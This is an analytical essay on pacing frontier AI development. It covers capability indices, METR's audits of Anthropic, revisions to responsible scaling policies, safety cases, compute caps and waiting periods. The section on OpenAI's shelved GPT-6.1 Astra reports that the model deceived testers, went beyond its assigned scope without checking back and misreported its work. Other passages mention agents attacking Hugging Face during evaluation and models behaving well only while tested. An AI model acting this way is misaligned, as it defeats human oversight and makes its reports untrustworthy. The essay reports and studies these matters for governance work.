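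The scores are less precise than they look. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. For several models of that period, the interval is three to five points wide, which equals roughly two to four months of progress. The units are also arbitrary. The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its predictions. A model that scores 180 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 150, and a ten-point gain may mean something quite different at each level.

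An agreement would also have to specify whose index it uses. Anthropic computes its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*. For example, Anthropic gives o3 a score of 149, two points higher than Epoch AI does. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public versions, which may favor Claude. Epoch AI also changed the statistical model behind its index on November 4, according to its *Our latest work*. Such revisions are good science, but a company near a limit could cross it without having changed anything.

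A combined score also doesn't show how good a model is at each skill. Two models could have the same score even if one is excellent at biology and mediocre at programming and the other is the reverse. If the nearest danger is a homemade virus, the first is much more worrying, but a limit on the score would apply equally to both. A developer could even make a model more dangerous while lowering its score, by improving one harmful skill and neglecting several harmless ones. The score also doesn't cover alignment, which developers have to examine separately, for instance in a safety case (a structured argument that a particular model is safe to use in a particular way).

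Developers can address the first problem by setting separate limits for the skills that matter most, such as hacking, biology and AI research. But they would then rely on fewer tests for each skill, and good tests are getting scarce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

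### AI's share of AI research

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, developers could measure it more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. For the first, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

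Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work. This method can cover far more work than people could read, but it relies on Claude to judge how important its own contribution was. The result also depends on what counts as leading. Anthropic says AI leads, rather than collaborates with people, when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

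A cutoff like that can make a modest change look dramatic. Suppose AI makes 45% of the important decisions in every project, and a project counts as AI-led when AI makes more than half. No projects are then AI-led. If AI's share of the decisions rises to 55% in each project, all of them are. Real projects vary, so the change would be more gradual, but the rise in the AI-led share from under 1% to 26% doesn't have to mean Claude was doing 26 times as much.

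The share of work AI does is also different from the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, or 1/(1 − 0.26). It could go even faster if AI also helped people with the work they led.

Other measures of the speed also have faults. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because it ignores the quality of the code. Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed such a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

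METR then made a much more thorough attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

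METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

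When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If research is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was very unsure about this split, and thought that other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Mowshowitz, who discussed the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was more alarmed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though Mowshowitz acknowledged that the estimates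 could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

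Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how a company sped up its research could help others do the same. But without those details, rivals in an agreement would have to rely on the evaluators for a figure that the evaluators themselves consider uncertain. OpenAI accepted a smaller risk of helping competitors when it published its losses, which gave them a clearer view of its position.

### Choosing a cut-off

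The speed of research, like the size of bombs, increases continuously, so an agreement would have to name a specific figure even though nothing special happens at that figure. A promise to slow down once AI is doing "a lot" of the research would let each company decide what counted as "a lot".

A limit is hard to apply when the measurement is too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading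 indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The two organizations had looked at much the same evidence and largely agreed about the danger, but still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

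With measurements this uncertain, the effect of a limit depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose developers agree on a limit of 2, and the uncertainty is always proportional to the range METR found for Anthropic's index, which was 1.5 to 2.8 around a central estimate of 1.9. If a company must show that it is below the limit, the top of its range has to be under 2, so it would have to slow down once its central estimate reached about 1.4. If others must show that the company is above the limit, the bottom of its range has to be over 2, so it could continue until its central estimate reached about 2.5.

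## Stopping when there is evidence of danger

The first AI company safety policies put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic published one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

A promise to stop when there is evidence of danger is a way around the problem that no single step looks like the one to stop at. People who disagree about when danger will arrive may still be able to agree in advance on what evidence would convince them that it had.

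### From a named danger to a halt

The developer first names a dangerous capability. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making and using a chemical or biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model for that capability. If a model has it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops training or withholds the model until they are.

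*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes this as two linked thresholds. When a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach another, and a developer that can't meet the second threshold should pause. The test result then triggers a required response, and outsiders can check whether the developer carried it out.

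### What became of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic loosened the details of its policy several times before it dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In October 2024 it repeated the promise but stopped specifying the tests in advance. Developers would instead argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

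In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and spread without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level the company had first set, was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop.

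Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are good. A threshold set in 2023, before anyone had seen the models it would apply to, could easily have been wrong. But NASA also had reasons when it stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed its rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

Anthropic (2026) removed the promise to pause in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic makes the usual argument against stopping alone and adds that a developer that paused would lose its ability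 to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The current policy has narrower promises, most of which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
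|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models clearly have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
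| Any other situation | No set delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

A close race against a rival with poor or unknown safeguards falls into the last row. A promise to stop would matter most in that situation, and Anthropic would also lose the most by keeping it. The current policy does not require Anthropic to delay even a highly capable model unless the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are clearly safe.

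Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make much of the risk unavoidable. That argument can be true for every company at once. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If any one of them stops, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls only from 41% to 34%.

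In February, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on AI companies' safety promises. Anthropic did at least announce the change before a halt was required, which is better than ignoring the promise at that point. But a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when competition gets stronger.

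### Why "may consider" scores badly

Anthropic's policy was still one of the most definite in the industry when Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

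The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better without inventing new practices.

Stelling and colleagues scored a promise to pause development much higher if it was worded as "we will" rather than "we may consider", because a framework is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do if a risk appears. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for a step this serious. They also left it unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it.

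A company might promise to stop training if a model helps novices complete more than half the steps in making a weapon. An auditor could test the model and check whether the company had stopped. If the company promises only to consider a pause when risks become "severe", it can continue after any test result and still say it kept its promise. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

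Companies can also drop definite thresholds. A draft of the framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had specific capability thresholds. xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework came out in August without them.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company could score well with a threshold so high that nothing would cross it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their rules. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped write the company G42's framework, which came third. The policy that came first was Anthropic's May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

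California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would legally count as a violation. Without a minimum standard for what a framework must promise, the fine gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

### Asking the developer to prove it

A good trigger is hard to write years before anyone has seen the model it will apply to. Pacing by safety case avoids this problem by requiring an argument about the model the developer has built. Westover (2026) describes this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project that argues against it. To deploy a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their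 concerns. Anthropic now recommends something similar for the whole industry, with third parties deciding which arguments are good enough.

To make such an argument, a developer usually claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment missed by its tests is very unlikely to be pervasive, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognize tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

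In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

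The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the auditors did not change any conclusions during the company's review. The auditors could not have halted anything, so the exercise tested only their judgment.

The reviewers agreed that the July models were low risk because they judged the models too weak to cause a catastrophe. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Once it fails, the case for safety has to depend on the safeguards and the model's alignment, which the reviewers found least convincing. Their verdict is therefore weak evidence that models a year later will be low risk too.

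Showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, likewise concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support a finding of very low risk.

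Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, their decisions would be confusing and controversial, and they would face great pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that they would approve dangerous models and that companies would continue much as before "with a stamp of approval". Without a clear standard, auditors could also favor some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

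Suppose auditors wrongly accept a bad safety case one time in five, and a company can revise its case and try again. If each judgment is independent of the others, the chance that the auditors accept a bad case within five attempts is 67%. Resubmission is desirable when the company has fixed the model in the meantime, but dangerous when it has changed only the argument.

The rule would have the opposite effect, though, if auditors applied it strictly. If no convincing safety case is possible for a dangerous model, they would reject every such model, and pacing by safety case would become a pause of unknown length. Westover accepts that it might stop progress for too long. The main disagreement is therefore over whether auditors would actually reject dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the outcome also depends on how hard alignment is. He thinks careful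 operation may be enough if Anthropic's present methods can solve alignment, but that things look grim for everyone if they can't.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In 2026, OpenAI stopped work or withheld a model several times because of evidence of danger. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on August 28.

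Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did so because it could not rule out the danger, so here the burden of proof favored caution. OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

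On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported what it had done. Yet *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. A model that works alone for longer gives its users fewer chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions or misreported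 what it did.

This is good evidence that test results can lead a company to hold back a valuable product despite commercial pressure, even without a law or an outside auditor. But the pressure was weaker than usual. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, and its chief executive had publicly backed a slowdown 16 days before. OpenAI also stopped a release rather than the development of better models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

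Outsiders can't easily use the decision to predict what would make OpenAI stop next time. Jain said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", but a rival could not use that bar in an agreement without knowing where it was. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because its deception was visible, and the same tests might not catch a model that deceived its testers more skillfully.

Companies can also draw different conclusions from the dangers they see. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. If each company uses its own trigger for pausing, the one with the stricter trigger bears the burden of the delay alone.

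### What is gained by waiting for evidence

The best reason to tie a stop to evidence is that it avoids unnecessary stops. Suppose a developer will build ten models, one of which is dangerous, and each stop lasts six months. Stopping before every model would add 60 months of delay. Now suppose the developer stops only when tests flag a model, and the tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5% of the time. The developer would stop 1.25 times on average, for a total delay of 7.5 months instead of 60, and would still have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous model.

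Westover acknowledges that delay postpones the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Westover also grants that it might be better to pause only once models can help a company secure its own systems. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds.

A stop based on evidence is also easier to justify to the people who lose by it. A doctor waiting for a model that writes better notes may accept a delay because the model deceived its testers. The delay is much harder to explain if the model passed every test but somebody fears the next model. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they need public support to keep a halt in place and need to tell people when it will end. If a failed test triggers the halt, they can say that it will end when a model passes.

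All of this depends on how often the tests catch a dangerous model, which nobody knows. If the rate in the example were 20% instead of 80%, the developer would lose only 3.9 months to stops but have a four-in-five chance of missing the dangerous model. The worse test would also seem more reassuring, because it would raise the alarm less often. This is why METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods is important.

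### Dangers that tests would catch, and those they would miss

Tests are best at finding dangers that somebody has thought of, that the model displays when tested, and that appear before they do serious harm. Hacking skill and the ability to help with known kinds of weapons fit this description, as long as testers work hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Clumsy deception does too, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

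They are much worse at finding dangers that nobody has listed. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process for identifying new kinds of risk. Tests can also miss misbehavior if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. And a company that tests only before release may test too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, which is why its newer checks also apply before internal use.

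Westover imagines a company with a magic box that predicts, without error, whether deploying a particular model would cause direct harm. Westover thinks relying on the box alone would still be a mistake. Even if the company always followed the box's predictions, a government could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, and use it. If the box blocked releases, companies might also release fewer models and avoid tests in which a model could do damage, so the public would know less about what the best models can do.

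Promises to stop later also do little for coordination between countries. Westover argues that a company that slows down now, and gives something up to do so, shows that it is serious in a way that a company promising to stop later does not. A halt that begins when a test fails could take other governments by surprise and leave them too little time to negotiate. It also would not bind developers that had made no such promise. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their comparison.

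Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see the edge, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Anthropic's policy once allowed for this with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

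A fixed margin also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate in Anthropic's current policy, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, as the policy defines doubling, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the margin lasts five months. At the speed Hammond projected for full automation, the same margin would last two or three days. METR took eleven weeks just to assess Anthropic's research speed. Westover would therefore limit the speed of progress first and develop a science of risk assessment while the limit is in force.

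## Limiting speed without waiting for a danger point

A speed limit can begin before anyone knows where the danger threshold is. Developers who plan to stop at the threshold have to recognize it when they reach it, but a speed limit applies to every step, so nobody has to identify the dangerous one. The doctor still gets a better model for writing notes, but some months later.

A limit also gives people longer to notice trouble. Gradual release depends on a range in which models can deceive their testers but cannot yet do irreparable harm. Suppose this range covers seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, developers would spend six months in it. They would have only three months if progress became twice as fast. A limit that halved the recent rate would give them a year, even if nobody knew where the range began.

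Slowing development could also give institutions more time to act. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of AI models lasts. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety rules, since someone could oppose detailed rules on how models must behave and still want slower progress so that security teams have time to react. Leicht thinks pacing could even spare the industry harsher measures, because frightened politicians with no better method ready may shut down a lab or ban new models.

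Leicht describes three ways to pace AI development. Governments could limit what goes into AI research, require developers to pass safety checks before going further, or allow only so much progress at a time. Limiting progress is the most direct, but it relies on capability scores, so it is subject to all their faults. Most of the detailed proposals so far limit an input instead, either the compute that companies use for research or the AI models that help to do it.

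### Capping the compute spent on capabilities

The AI Futures Project would begin with disclosure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, including details such as who started it, how long it took and which model it used. The company would then sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

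Once rivals can trust these figures, they can agree to change them. The table shows Larsen and Dean's example of a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
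| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This kind of slowdown gives customers more than twice as much compute as before, so it is easier to win support for than a pause. Leicht says that Mark Zuckerberg, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to serving customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of recursive self-improvement) by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If a company's compute quadruples every year, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% sets its research compute back by about twelve and a half months.

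By the same calculation, the company's total compute would grow so fast that, with the cap fixed at 15%, it would be using as much compute on research after about a year as it did before the cap. To hold research compute steady, the cap would have to fall from 15% to under 4% in the first year. Larsen and Dean do not expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

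Lifland and colleagues had suggested a stricter version in August. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be giving it to its rivals.

Governments could combine a cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it, which would slow companies gradually as they approached the cap, and a limit on single training runs, which would make cheating harder. A tax on every answer a model gives, or a ban on new data centers, would also slow customers' use of AI. That may suit someone whose main worry is lost jobs, but it is an indirect way to slow research.

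### Making each new model wait

A better model speeds up research even when compute is plentiful, and a waiting period delays that speedup. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes such a period as part of a law for frontier developers. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas.

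Under the proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to allow the routine engineering help that AI models have given for years but prevent full recursive self-improvement without human intervention, which he thinks may soon be possible.

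Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research but can use it for safety and security work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and takes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company.

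Research continues during the wait because the company keeps using its previous model. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once it is in use. The table shows how many months each model takes to build.

| Model | No wait | Two-week wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 6.25 | 7 |
| Third | 3 | 3.25 | 4 |
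| Fourth | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 23.25 | 24.25 | 27 |

With a two-month wait, the company works on the second model at the old speed for the first two months. The remaining ten months' worth of work takes five months at the new speed, so the wait delays the model by one month. The rule doesn't affect the first model and adds only a sixth to the time for the second, but it doubles the time for the fifth. By then, the company finishes a model before it may use the previous one. A waiting period therefore slows development most when progress is fastest, and it would prevent a chain reaction in which each day's model builds the next day's.

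This example uses invented numbers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the real delays using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

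These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models by 1% at a time might never have to wait, unless the rule counted the small steps together.

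Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar delays to the arrival of superintelligence: 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support. Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. In his first essay he hoped for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time.

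Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when training starts. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this build-up of unused methods a software overhang. It could cause a burst of progress once training starts, and spies could steal the methods before then.

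The delay had purposes besides slowing capabilities. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 other technical staff are moving to safety and security work. If this work makes the next model safer, the delay will have brought more benefit than the three days alone.

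A cap and a waiting period work well together, because a cap slows experiments from the day it starts and a waiting period does more later on. Two of the project's members, elifland and romeo, make this case in the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

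### What the extra time has to buy

Slower progress is not automatically safer. The economist Li Gan distinguishes the risk of each new step, when nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave, from the risk that builds up each month a powerful model is in use and has more chances to do harm. Going slowly leaves the first risk unchanged and adds months of the second.

Gan adds up these risks as a total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose the steps add a total of 0.5 to H and each month adds 0.02. Over 18 months, H is 0.86 and the probability is 58%. If developers take the same steps over 36 months and learn nothing, H rises to 1.22 and the probability to 70%. If they use the time for safety research that halves both kinds of risk throughout, H is 0.61 and the probability falls to 46%.

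*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for dividing a company's compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research.

| Rule | What the company must do | What an inspector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and safety research at least a set share each | How the company classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes |
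| Pause, with all compute for customers | Stop capabilities and safety research | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Move the compute for capabilities research to safety | That capabilities research has stopped and the safety compute does safety work |
| Lag on research models | Use models some months old for capabilities research | Which models the researchers use |
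| Safety floor | Take compute for safety from customers and leave capabilities research alone | How the company classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe would exceed a limit | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Only the risk ceiling requires anyone to measure danger. It fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, so a company has to go more slowly if safety research proves less useful than people hoped. Under a rule that fixes how it divides its compute, the company would instead keep to its schedule and accept more danger.

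Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline. In the article's main scenario, the ceiling is close to a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months in all.

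Without any protection, the last model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all the company's compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months, but the company also needs some compute to build the models. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

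One of Gan's plans is nearly as good as any rule could be. The company spends its first months entirely on safety research, then starts its original development schedule. In the scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can do the development research it had planned with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 21% more productive than the minimum any rule would need, and it may work with a smaller margin.

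At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it from the first two. The five-year loss is small because most of the value comes late, when compute is plentiful and the models are better. A company that served nobody for two years would lose its income, so somebody else would have to pay for the research. If safety research is as productive as assumed in the scenario, the version of the plan that loses the least customer value has the company spend only 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

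These results depend heavily on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan took the 75% and the other judgments behind the scenario from the AI Futures Project. The plan also depends on lessons from early models holding for stronger ones, and OpenAI has cautioned that they may not. The rival appears only as a deadline, so it cannot speed up or slow down in response. The figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting the chance of catastrophe.

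A companion article, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), complicates the case for a speed limit. It models a company that takes compute from customers for safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capabilities research alone. This delays nothing, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. Among the rules Gan tested with the same loss to customers, also cutting capabilities research improved these results by at most one percentage point. Most of the benefit in that case therefore comes from the safety research rather than from going slowly. The year's delay could reduce the risk much further, to 8% rather than 51%, but with a much greater loss to customers.

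### Whether better algorithms escape the limit

Efficiency gains quickly undermine a limit on the size of each training run. They are less of a problem for a limit on all research compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

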